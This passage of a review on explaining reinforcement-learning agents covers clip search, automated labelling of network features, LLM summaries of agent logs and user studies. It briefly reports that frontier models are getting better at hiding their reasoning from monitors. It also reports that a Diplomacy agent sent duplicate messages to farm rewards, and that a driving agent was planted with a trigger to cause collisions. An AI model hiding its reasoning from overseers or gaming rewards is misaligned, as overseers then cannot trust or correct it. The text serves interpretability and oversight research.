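The preparation is mostly finding inputs that a reader can understand. VIPER's Pong tree needed a symbolic description of the game, Topin and Veloso needed yes-or-no features, and Veronese and colleagues wrote their terms by hand. For an agent that sees only pixels, somebody would first have to build a program that finds the objects on the screen, which may take far more work for a self-driving car than for Pong.

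The features most natural to people may also divide an agent's decisions badly. Terra and colleagues give the example of an engineer who calls a mobile signal's quality "high" when it exceeds 13 decibels. If the agent's behaviour changes at 10, moving the threshold there can make the program match the agent better, but "high" then no longer means what the engineer expects. They offer a way to choose thresholds automatically and also let experts set their own.

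When an agent changes, a person may have to read its rules again too. Veronese and colleagues measure how far two sets of rules differ in wording and, separately, in the actions they produce. For a car crossing a junction, the wording kept changing throughout training, while the actions settled more steadily. The two warehouse robots also became more alike in their actions but not in the wording of their rules. A person comparing two versions line by line could therefore spend hours on differences that hardly affect behaviour. A program could use the second measure to identify which actions have changed, so that the person rereads only the rules that produce them.

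These measures need no human subjects, so they are easy to repeat for every new agent. Veronese and colleagues present theirs as objective measures of explainability, and Terra and colleagues count conditions and contradictions for a similar purpose. But none of these measures directly captures readability, which depends on how long people take and what they understand. The usual argument for short models is that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two, a finding Rudin and colleagues cite. By that standard, even a list of 20 conditions is too long to keep in mind, although a person can still look things up in it.

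In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet recommend analysing a large agent's trained network itself rather than extracting a simpler model from it. They argue that extraction takes a lot of computation, and that models designed to be simple often perform worse and miss behaviour that emerges when several agents interact. Direct methods work on an existing network without changing its design. Some also let researchers edit the network, for example to remove an unwanted association without retraining it.

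Their case is strongest where no small model can do the job, as with Terra and colleagues' rules for landing a spacecraft. But they offer arguments and research proposals, and don't compare the two approaches experimentally. They also concede that direct methods can produce illusions, that their measurements often have little predictive power, and that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate them. They mostly use "scaling" to mean that a method can run on large networks and many agents. A person may still have to make sense of the output, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

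## Answering questions on demand and automating the reading

People often inspect an agent with a particular question in mind, such as how a driving agent behaves when it changes lanes behind another car. Five clips or a tree with hundreds of branches might contain the answer, but the person would still have to find it. Search tools let people find the relevant recordings directly. Language models can also read the recordings, or the agent's network, and report what they find.

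### Searching for a kind of behaviour

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that finds clips of an agent to match a user's request. In the main example, the agent drives on a four-lane motorway. The user chooses from drop-down menus how a clip should begin and end, and what should happen in between. For instance, the user might request clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, is no longer behind a car at some point, and ends in lane 4.

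The system works like this:

1. The agent drives in a simulator, and the system stores every state.
2. An expert chooses a list of yes-or-no facts, called *predicates*, such as "in lane 1" or "behind a car". The expert also writes code that works out from the cars' coordinates whether each one is true, so nobody has to label states by hand.
3. The system translates the user's choices into a formula in *temporal logic*, which expresses the order of events with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until".
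4. It turns the formula into an *automaton*, a simple program that reads the stored states one at a time and stops when a matching sequence has just ended.
5. A second automaton reads backwards from that point to find where the sequence began. The system cuts out the clip and continues searching after it.

Suppose the agent's lanes in six consecutive states are 2, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the user wants clips that go from lane 1 to lane 4. The first automaton stops at the sixth state. The second reads backward from there to the third state, the last one in lane 1, so the clip consists of states three to six.

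The system reads each recording at most twice. In a test with ten queries, the search took 0.19 seconds on average, less than building the automaton or producing the video. The user can therefore find a rare behaviour quickly if it occurs in the recordings and the user asks for it.

Users need some knowledge to ask good questions. The motorway menus allow 30,000 queries and a version for Frogger allows almost 11 billion, but every query uses predicates that an expert chose in advance. Users of the motorway version wanted to ask about the agent's speed and its distance from other cars, which the menus did not offer. Some also confused being behind a car with having a car behind them.

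Users also have to understand what a query leaves out. Amitai and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to know how well the Frogger agent crosses the road could ask for clips that start before the road and end before the river, but every such clip shows a frog that survived the crossing. One participant in their study made a similar mistake, adding a final lane to a query while hoping to see the agent fail to reach it. The experimenter had to explain that the system shows only clips that satisfy the query. An empty result is also ambiguous, because the agent may avoid the behaviour or the recordings may contain no opportunity for it.

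The hardest part is knowing which behavior to suspect. A search would quickly find a driving agent's encounters with pedestrians, but only if someone thought to look for them. Amitai and colleagues propose that people start with a HIGHLIGHTS summary for a general impression, then use queries to follow up anything odd.

Ordinary language would be easier to use than menus, but it is often too vague for a search. In early trials, people asked for clips in which "the Frog takes time before jumping on a log", without specifying how much time. Terra and colleagues use a language model to translate questions such as "When will you uptilt?" into database queries. The query retrieves the relevant decisions from about 10,000 recorded steps, and their program uses templates to turn these into a sentence. The language model never writes the answer, so it cannot add false details about the agent. It could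 still misread the question, and the user would then get an accurate answer to a different question.

### Labelling the parts of a network

Search tools work on an agent's behaviour. For the network itself, a person would normally have to study one part at a time, as researchers did with the 96 channels of the Sokoban network. A language model can take over much of this work:

1. A program runs the network on many inputs and records how strongly a particular unit responds to each.
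2. A language model sees the inputs that produced the strongest responses and proposes a short label for the unit.
3. A language model that sees only the label predicts the unit's responses to other inputs.
4. The program scores the label by how closely the predictions match the actual responses.

The table shows an invented unit in a Pong network and two possible labels. Responses run from 0 to 10.

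| Screen | Actual response | Prediction from "ball close to the agent's paddle" | Prediction from "ball moving up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball near the agent, moving up | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Ball near the agent, moving down | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ball near the opponent, moving up | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Ball in the middle, moving down | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Correlation with actual response | | 0.96 | 0.12 |

The second label would have looked plausible to someone who saw only the first screen. Using it to predict the responses to the other screens shows that it is wrong, without any human effort.

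OpenAI used this procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 labelled about 307,000 units in GPT-2, a much smaller model, but only a little over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or higher. One reason is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were mostly labelling *features* instead of units. They find these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to represent the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. A feature is more likely than a unit to have a single meaning. Newer scoring methods need less computation because they just ask a language model whether a label fits a given excerpt.

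The number of labels is now itself a problem. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a typical sparse autoencoder has more than 10,000 features, and that people still have to go through their labels. They had a language model rate each label for how much it might reveal about an agent's behaviour, discard the uninformative ones and group the rest. This amounts to applying sparsity of analysis to the output of another explanation method.

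High scores can also be misleading. Yan and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which features from randomized networks scored similarly to features from trained ones. A randomized network has learned nothing, but some of its features may still respond consistently to a particular word. A good score therefore shows that a label describes when a feature is active, but not whether the network uses the feature.

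Finding out requires an experiment, such as removing the feature and seeing what changes. Some systems now propose and run such experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) describes a language model that can create and edit images, run them through an image-recognition network and revise its hypothesis about what a unit detects. To test whether a unit responds to bow ties, for example, it can remove the bow tie from a picture and check whether the response falls. The AI agents that Du and Chung used on the Sokoban network went much further and planned a whole investigation.

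Automating experiments could save more time than automating labels. If a machine could reliably run tests like those of Atrey and colleagues, researchers could check claims based on saliency maps, most of which now go untested. Someone would still have to judge whether the machine had chosen a fair test.

### Describing an agent from its logs

A language model can also describe an agent without seeing its network. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) start from states and actions, partly because earlier attempts to have language models interpret agents' internal signals had limited success.

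One method first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. To explain a decision, it takes the path through the tree that leads to that action, such as "room 3 is unexplored" followed by "room 4 is explored". It gives a language model this path, a description of the task and some examples, and the model writes the explanation. The tree limits how much the model has to infer about the agent's reasons.

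To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues wrote three simple policies for a pair of search-and-rescue robots, so that they knew the reasons for the robots' actions. Under the first, the robots clear rubble and help victims as soon as they find them. Under the second, they explore every room before doing either. Under the third, they move in a fixed pattern regardless of what they find. The researchers checked GPT-4's explanations by hand, 20 at a time. The table shows how often the explanations identified the right strategy. In the first two rows, the robot's current move was consistent with either strategy.

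| Robots' strategy | With path from the tree | With logged states and actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed pattern | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that rescue robots were trying to rescue people, so it looked fairly competent when they were and useless when they followed a different strategy. Someone who had tested only the rescue strategy might have concluded that the logs were enough.

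The explanations were less reliable for predicting the robots' next actions. Given the path from the tree, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 95 per cent of cases when a search-first robot was still on its way to a goal, but in only 40 per cent when a rescue-first robot was about to reach its goal. The second figure was lower because the path covered the current decision and contained little about what would follow. From the logs of the robots with a fixed pattern, GPT-4 predicted almost two-thirds of the next actions correctly but never identified why the robots took them.

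Admoni and colleagues use a language model to describe an agent's whole policy. Their system, SySLLM, turns each observation and action into a sentence, collects 50 episodes, and prompts GPT-4 to summarize the agent's habits, strengths and weaknesses. It generates ten summaries, compares their meanings numerically, and picks a moderately typical one, because the most typical summaries tend to be too general and the least typical too specific.

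Six experts checked SySLLM's summaries of six agents that moved through simple grid worlds, with three experts for each agent. Before checking them, the experts watched about two minutes of play and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries included 81 per cent of the experts' points on average, and the experts accepted 82 per cent of SySLLM's points. Both figures count partial matches as half. The experts may have rejected some true points because two minutes of video did not show the behaviour.

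One rejected point was that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The logs record what the agent sees and does, so they cannot show that it checks anything. Other points were easy to verify without an expert. One summary stated that an agent usually finished in 15 to 25 steps. Its average over 500 episodes was 20.25 steps.

These systems shorten the reading from 50 episodes to a few paragraphs, but they require preparation. Zhang and colleagues' tree needs named features, and SySLLM needs a program that turns states into sentences. Such a program is easy to write for a small grid but harder for a camera image, although image-captioning models could help.

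### When the agent is a language model

Some of the most widely used agents are themselves language models that developers train further by reinforcement learning. In a 2025 survey, Cheng and colleagues called explaining the effects of this training an open challenge. These agents' records look easier to interpret than Pong frames, because the agents write messages, call software tools and often set out their reasoning in words. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, which makes it a less reliable guide.

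Length is the more immediate obstacle. Yan and colleagues studied a language model that learned to play Diplomacy, a board game where seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. Two training runs produced 6,400 records of about 50,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) each. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one record would take two and a half hours to read. All 6,400 would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

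The researchers mostly used a sample of 900 records from the successful run and had machines read them in two ways.

A language model shortened each 50,000-token record to about 10,000 tokens, then condensed the 36 summaries from each stage of training into a single 10,000-token summary. A stronger model used these to generate 14 hypotheses about how the agent had changed. By then, each record accounted for only about 280 tokens on average. This much compression could preserve a habit that appeared in hundreds of games, but might easily lose a single strange episode.

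The second method ran the full text through a separate language model, Gemma 3, and a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features. These features describe the text, not the Diplomacy agent's own network. A program searched for features that became more or less common during training, and a language model labelled and grouped the most promising ones.

The summaries described broad changes, such as growing hostility to the player in charge of Germany and fewer mistakes with software tools. The features showed details of style, such as a tendency to pose as Napoleon, and that the agent had begun sending duplicate messages. It had an incentive to do this because each message earned a small reward. More surprisingly, the agent also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple keyword search confirmed that both kinds of duplicate had become more common.

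The features may also have given an early sign of trouble. In the successful run, a feature connected with ending a phase of the game began to change at the sixth training step, while in the failed run it stayed about the same. The rewards of the two runs did not separate until the ninth step. But the researchers already knew which run had failed and compared only one run of each kind, so the same feature might not give a warning in another run.

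Three developers of the training environment rated the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 90 per cent of the summariser's hypotheses worth exploring, compared with 85 per cent of those from grouped features and 63 per cent of those from single features.

The summariser, which had ranked first, came last in a test based on prediction. A language model saw two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which was later, with and without a hypothesis to help it. Hypotheses from 26 of 29 grouped features and 9 of 20 single features significantly improved its accuracy, but only 3 of the summariser's 14 did. When people did the task, 7 of 12 grouped features and 1 of 6 summariser hypotheses raised their accuracy.

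The test puts the summariser at a disadvantage, because a 250-token excerpt cannot show a strategy that unfolds over a whole game. It also probably overrates the features. For a behaviour that supposedly increased, the late excerpt came from passages where that behaviour occurred, while the early one was random. A hypothesis could therefore pass because the behaviour was easy to recognise, even if it had been just as common early on. Measurements across all 900 records give stronger evidence of an increase.

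The researchers also tested ten of the grouped hypotheses by adding them to the instructions of a model that had not trained on the game. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.65. They ran only ten games with each set of instructions, so part of the gain may be luck, and the result does not show which of the ten hypotheses helped.

### Who checks the machine reader

All these systems can make mistakes, so someone has to check their output, and a person who checks everything saves no time. People also can't simply rely on their sense of what sounds right. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 29 participants marked anything in the explanations that seemed false or illogical. The researchers found no significant link between the passages people marked and the ones that were false, and concluded that people cannot reliably detect invented claims. But their estimate was very imprecise. The odds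 of marking an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained an invented claim, and the data are compatible with anything from about 0.3 to 10 times.

The simplest way to verify the machine's claims is to have a person check a random sample. If the person checks 300 claims and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, by the same calculation as for rare failures. At a minute per claim this takes five hours, whether the machine made 1,000 claims or a million. The person needs to see the evidence for each claim. Yan and colleagues had a language model find passages in the original records that illustrated each of the summariser's hypotheses, which is a practical way to provide that evidence.

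But checking a sample of claims can reveal only the machine's errors, not its omissions. To find omissions, a person has to read some of the original records without the machine's help, as Admoni and colleagues' experts did with their two minutes of video. A person would need 75 hours to read just 30 of the Diplomacy records, and would probably miss anything that happens in one game in a hundred.

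Automatic scoring avoids this work by measuring how well an explanation predicts behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that describes itself as refusing requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but an accurate description of it shows exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little. A program can check the description against thousands of requests.

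The weakness of this approach is that false details may not affect the predictions. *MaxIM* (2026) explains why with an argument from information theory. Predicting whether an agent will win takes at most one bit of information, while a summary of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold up to 100 × log₂ 50,000, or about 1,560 bits. Many different summaries would therefore lead to the same prediction, and a language model rewarded only for prediction can fill the remaining space with plausible inventions. Consistent with this argument, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between invented claims and how accurately GPT-4 predicted the robots' actions.

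Scoring each claim separately would leave less room for such details. Terra and colleagues do something similar when they turn their sentences into rules and compare the rules' actions with the agent's. A claim that leads to no prediction, such as the one about checking for walls, could then be removed.

A third kind of test uses questions with known answers. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) obtained exact answers from a model checker, a program that checks every possible state of a small environment. They asked three language models questions such as which action was best and which of two states was safer. Across seven environments, the strongest model, Qwen3.5, got 85 per cent right and the others got 70 and 43 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for random answers. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 got only 59 per cent right,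 compared with 53 per cent for random answers.

These questions are about the environment, not a particular trained agent. Gross and Spieker argue that a language model that answers them incorrectly cannot faithfully explain any policy in that environment. This is true of explanations that call an action safe or sensible, but a model could accurately report that an agent always turns right at a wall without knowing whether the agent should. Exact answers are also available only for environments small enough to check completely.

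Researchers can test a machine reader by planting a behaviour in an agent and checking whether the reader finds it. Amitai and colleagues built a driving agent that behaved normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, when a second policy took over and tried to cause a collision. They used this agent to test people working with the search system, but it could also test a machine reader. Admoni and colleagues included an agent that acted at random to see whether GPT-4 would invent a strategy for it. GPT-4's summary correctly described the agent's behaviour as unstructured.

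Testing a reader on planted behaviours can reveal what it omits, which checking a sample of its claims cannot. If a reader finds 18 of 20, its true success rate with similar behaviours is probably between 68 and 99 per cent. Its rate may be lower for faults that arise in training, because those may be less obvious than faults that researchers invent. The choice of behaviours can also hide a reader's assumptions. GPT-4 would have done reasonably well on robots that put rescue first, and only the robots with less expected habits showed that it was guessing. Using a second language model as a judge may not help if it makes the same guess.

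## Whether people understand an agent better from less

Clips, short rule lists and machine-written summaries save effort only if people still learn what they need from them. Researchers have tested this on people, mainly with clips, and the results depend a good deal on what the researchers count as understanding.

### What the experiments measure

Most studies measure one or more of four outcomes: how well people predict an agent's next action, how often they choose the better of two agents, how satisfied or confident they feel, and how long they take. Some also ask people what an agent is trying to achieve.

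The claim that people can put in less effort without understanding less holds only if they spend less time and their predictions or choices get no worse. Prediction is a stricter test of understanding than choice, because someone who sees a ghost catch one of two Ms. Pacman agents may pick the better agent without knowing what either will do next. Satisfaction affects whether people keep using a tool, but it is weak evidence for the claim, since a person can be happy with a misleading video.

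To test directly whether people understand an agent better from less material, an experiment has to give some people less than others. Most experiments on clips show everyone about the same amount and vary how a program selects the clips. If people understand an agent better from five selected clips than from five random ones, a selected summary can probably match a somewhat longer random one, but the result doesn't show how much longer.

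### Better clips of the same length

Amir and Amir used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to recruit 40 people for their first experiment and 48 for their second. Participants learned the rules of Ms. Pacman, passed a quiz and compared pairs of agents that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. For each pair, they watched a five-clip summary of each agent and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents if they picked the better one. The clips did not show the score.

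HIGHLIGHTS clips show moments when the agent's choice of action matters most. In the first experiment, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with these clips as with the first clips of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips in all three comparisons. Compared with random clips, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with the more varied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

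Huber and colleagues found a similar advantage with agents that used deep networks. They divided 134 people into four groups, two of which saw only video clips. People who saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose the better agent in an average of 2.1 of three comparisons. Those who saw random clips averaged 1.63, little better than the 1.5 expected from guessing. The selected clips also helped people identify the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. On this task, which subtracted points for wrong objects, people who saw the selected clips scored 2.5 and those who saw random clips scored 1.5.

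HIGHLIGHTS was less helpful when all the agents were fairly good. Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to compare three Frogger agents with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Many people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries failed to recognize the best agent, apparently because one clip showed it hopping between logs in a way that looked indecisive. People who saw clips of the agents' disagreements did significantly better in all three comparisons.

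In a second experiment, 45 people watched both kinds of summary for driving agents and judged, for example, which of two agents gave higher priority to keeping its distance. The disagreement clips had a significant advantage for one of the two pairs of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent all happened to show it in the bottom lane. Such coincidences could change a study's result because everyone typically watches the same few HIGHLIGHTS clips. An experiment with 74 viewers may test only three summaries of each kind.

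Sequeira and Gervasio made one of the few comparisons between different amounts of material. One of their 11 kinds of summary was a single continuous clip of a Frogger agent getting from a bad situation to a good one. People who saw this clip judged the agents' relative performance with an error of 0.12 for the levels the agents could reach and 0.02 for how much help they needed, where 0 is a correct judgement and 1 is the largest error. Both errors were well below those for the summary with six types of clip.

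However, when people judged where each agent spent its time, they made smaller errors with the six-clip summary for two of the three agents. A single clip of a recovery shows an agent's normal strategy quite well, but it can leave out whole areas of the game.

### Adding an explanation to each clip

The other two groups in Huber and colleagues' experiment watched the same kinds of clips with green saliency maps laid over them. The maps did not significantly improve performance on any task. In the most promising results, people with maps chose correctly between agents more often when the clips were random (65 per cent, compared with 54 per cent without maps), and described the agents' strategies better in writing when the clips were selected. Either result could be due to chance. Among people who saw random clips, those with maps scored lower on average at naming the important objects, 0.73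 compared with 1.5.

Participants seem to have made little use of the saliency maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the green areas. In pilot studies, some people mistook an agent that had not yet learned what was important for a good one, because its attention was spread widely and it seemed to be considering more information. Huber and colleagues also suspect that maps in a moving video are harder to follow than still ones. They cite two earlier experiments that had people predict an agent's actions from saliency maps and found no clear advantage.

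A more explicit explanation worked better. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents that learn a separate Q-value for each kind of reward and choose actions by the total. A driving agent might have separate Q-values for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. A bar chart of these values shows the agent's estimate of how much of each reward an action will bring.

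The researchers tested the charts with 127 people who watched driving agents and 159 who watched Pacman agents. Participants saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without charts, and judged which of two rewards each agent prioritized. The charts significantly improved their answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and combining it with the charts was no better overall than using the charts with random moments.

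Combining HIGHLIGHTS moments with charts did seem to help when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent received eight points for speeding up and five for changing lanes. About 55 per cent of people who saw HIGHLIGHTS moments with charts ranked these correctly, compared with 44 per cent of those who saw random moments with charts. In the two groups that saw only videos, 18 and 26 per cent did. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33 per cent.

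The groups with charts saw one still image of each moment instead of a video, so they watched much less of the agent's play and still understood its priorities better. This supports the idea that people can understand an agent better from less, but only for questions about its priorities. The charts show almost directly which reward an agent values most, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the charts. They used completion times to screen out people who rushed, but did not report whether the charts saved time. The method also requires an agent that has been trained from the start to learn its rewards separately.

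### Letting people choose what to watch

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without technical training could use their search system. After about ten minutes of training, 38 participants matched queries with videos or descriptions. Their accuracy was about 90 per cent on four of the six questions. The whole session took 32 minutes on average. Participants considered the system effective but were neutral about its efficiency, and some found the instructions difficult.

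The second experiment compared the system with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips on a debugging task. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to work out what made a driving agent start aiming for other cars. They first guessed the trigger from two sample videos, then used their assigned tool to check and revise their guess. An exact answer scored three points, a list of first guesses that included the exact trigger scored two, and a partly correct answer scored one.

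| | Search system | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 8 | 5 |
| Average score for first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Students who found the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |
| Median number of clips watched while checking | 24 | 30 |

Searchers improved on their first guesses and watched a third fewer clips on average than the other group, though much of that difference comes from one student in that group, who watched 108 clips, including repeats. Searchers who found the exact trigger watched more clips on average (39) than those who did not (21), so some people may have watched less because they stopped too soon.

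The number of clips also leaves out other work. Searchers had to learn the system, and then wrote about six queries each while checking their guesses. Amitai and colleagues report that sessions lasted 45 minutes on average but do not compare the two groups' times.

The interviews explain the change in scores better than the averages do. Three of the five students who used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer answer because they could not ask for clips that would test their idea. The program also tended to choose moments just before a crash, which did not always include the event that caused it. Students who could search were able to look for the suspected trigger and see whether the behaviour followed. Because there were so few students and the lead researcher was present at every session, the experiment is more useful for showing how people investigate an agent than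 for measuring how much searching helps.

### Summarizing a team of agents

A person who inspects a team of robots has to understand each one and also how they work together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarize teams in which each robot acts on what it can see nearby. Their program works like this:

1. It lists the tasks each robot completed, in order.
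2. It merges the lists into one diagram, in which each task appears once with the names of the robots that did it.
3. It draws an arrow between two tasks if a robot did one straight after the other.
4. It removes any arrow that the others already imply.

Suppose one robot puts out a fire and another clears rubble, and then both rescue the same victim. The diagram has arrows from the fire and the rubble to the victim, but none between the fire and the rubble, because their order is unknown.

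For a team of nine robots with seven tasks, the new method's diagrams had eight nodes on average, while the alternative, a set of graphs with one per robot, had 534 nodes in total. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because each diagram covers one episode and the graphs cover 100. The diagram was different for each of the 100 episodes, so reading them all would mean reading about 800 nodes.

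To shorten this for users, the program shows only the three most frequent plans, as a table of who does what and a list of rules about order. This works when plans repeat, but in the nine-robot example no plan occurred more than once.

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each person answered six questions with each method, such as whether one task always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference. Response times were comparable, and sometimes shorter with the new summaries for questions about which robots were most likely to do a task.

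This is one of the few experiments that measured both understanding and time. People learned more from the new summaries than from the separate graphs, in about the same time. But the two differed in more than the amount of material. The summaries stated how the robots cooperated, while people given the graphs had to work that out by comparing them.

A second experiment, with 21 people, tested short written answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they fail to do it and what they do next. The new answers include conditions that *may* apply, while the older method leaves out this uncertainty. People made significantly more correct predictions with the new answers for all three types of question, so part of the improvement came from adding information. The extra conditions did not increase people's response times.

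### How complexity affects reading time

The number of words or rules is only a rough guide to how long an explanation takes to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote lists of rules about which food and medicine suited imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the recommendation.

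The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often conditions were repeated, and how many new concepts the rules defined. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, for both food and medicine and in all three tasks.

An earlier account of this research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reports that each additional concept added 8.4 seconds to the response time for food and 4.6 seconds for medicine. People were 15.3 seconds faster for food and 11.8 seconds faster for medicine when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions each time instead of giving it a name. The researchers had expected the opposite, because naming the combination makes the rules shorter. A surrogate model that saves space by defining new terms may therefore take longer to read.

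None of these changes affected accuracy much. People took longer on harder explanations instead, so a study that measures only accuracy will miss most of the extra effort. At these rates, three extra concepts would add 14 to 25 seconds per question, or two to four hours for someone answering one question about each of 540 explanations.

Other evidence suggests that an explanation can be too short. Lage and colleagues cite a study of a recommendation system in which people needed complete explanations to understand accurately how it worked, and two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. But they also cite an experiment on house prices in which longer explanations made a model's predictions harder to work out. These studies give no reason to assume that the shortest explanation is the best, though none of them involved reinforcement learning agents.

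### When people misjudge what they have learned

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of how well they understand the agent. Towers and colleagues asked people to guess the goals of Ms. Pacman agents from four kinds of explanation. For all four, people's accuracy was unrelated to how easy they rated the task or how well they said they understood the explanation.

People who felt surer of their answers were more often right with only one kind of explanation, a video of the agent in a similar situation. When the explanation was a sentence describing the agent's next action, they were more often wrong. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for each of the four agents. For example, one agent tried to lose a life, but more people thought it was eating dots than recognized its real goal. Asking several people to read the same maps and taking a majority vote would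 have made the results worse.

Other studies also found that people's confidence or satisfaction did not match their performance. Amir and Amir found a mismatch between confidence and accuracy in both of their experiments. Amitai and Amir found that disagreement clips led to much better choices between Frogger agents, but to no significant differences in confidence or satisfaction. Septon and colleagues' reward charts improved people's answers, but people were no more satisfied with the charts than with the HIGHLIGHTS videos.

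The most surprising case is the first experiment by Boggess and colleagues, in which participants learned how many questions they had answered correctly before they rated each method. Even so, they rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. The researchers suggest that people may have preferred the familiar flowchart style of the other method.

People's opinions sometimes agree with their performance. When Huber and colleagues' participants analysed strategies, they were more satisfied with selected clips and also did better with them. In Boggess and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the better explanations higher on all seven qualities. Nobody can tell in advance whether opinions and performance will agree, so a person who stops reading when an agent seems clear may stop too early.

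### How much the experiments can support

Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers (23 per cent), about the same share as in Milani and colleagues' older count. Gyevnar and Towers add that researchers who involve people often ask only for their opinions.

| Study | Participants | Effect on understanding | Satisfaction or confidence | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir | 40 and 48 | Better choices with selected clips | Confidence did not reliably follow accuracy | Not compared |
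| Sequeira and Gervasio | 77 | Depended on the type of clip | Highest confidence with one continuous clip | Length of survey only |
| Huber and colleagues | 134 | Better with selected clips, no significant gain from saliency maps | Significantly higher in one of two tasks | No notable differences in viewing time |
| Amitai and Amir | 74 and 45 | Better for Frogger, mixed for driving | No significant difference | Used only for screening |
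| Septon and colleagues | 127 and 159 | Better with reward charts | Little difference | Used only for screening |
| Amitai and colleagues, debugging | 13 | Higher final score with search, but very few people | Higher with search | Average length of session, number of clips |
| Boggess and colleagues | 20 and 21 | Better with the new methods | Higher for one quality, then for all seven | No increase per question |
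| Towers and colleagues | 100 | Above chance overall mainly with videos | Ratings unrelated to accuracy | Recorded for each question |

Several experiments found an advantage for selected clips over random ones, which is fairly strong evidence that selection matters. But random clips are a weak standard, because an engineer with an hour could instead watch the agent freely, follow up anything odd and run some tests. None of these experiments compares a short summary with that kind of inspection, so they cannot show what a person loses by relying on the summary.

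Most participants were also beginners who spent less than an hour on the task. In Huber and colleagues' pilot studies, people who knew reinforcement learning found saliency maps easier to interpret, and one participant in the main experiment mentioned a learning curve. A specialist who inspects agents every week might gain more from the maps than a beginner, or need fewer clips.

The agents were simple too. They played Pacman or Frogger, drove on a straight road or moved around a grid, and the researchers usually gave them clearly different skills or goals. Noticing that an agent seeks out power pills is much easier than finding a fault that appears once in 1,000 episodes. The hidden trigger in the driving experiment was the closest to a realistic fault, and only five of 13 students identified it exactly.

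To test the claim directly, researchers could give different groups of people 5, 20 or 80 clips of the same agent, record how long they took, and ask them to predict its actions in new situations. The study would have to be fairly large, because a small one could miss a real loss of understanding. If people who saw 80 clips got 60 per cent of predictions right, researchers would need about 300 independent answers from each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a drop of ten percentage points with fewer clips, assuming there was no real drop.
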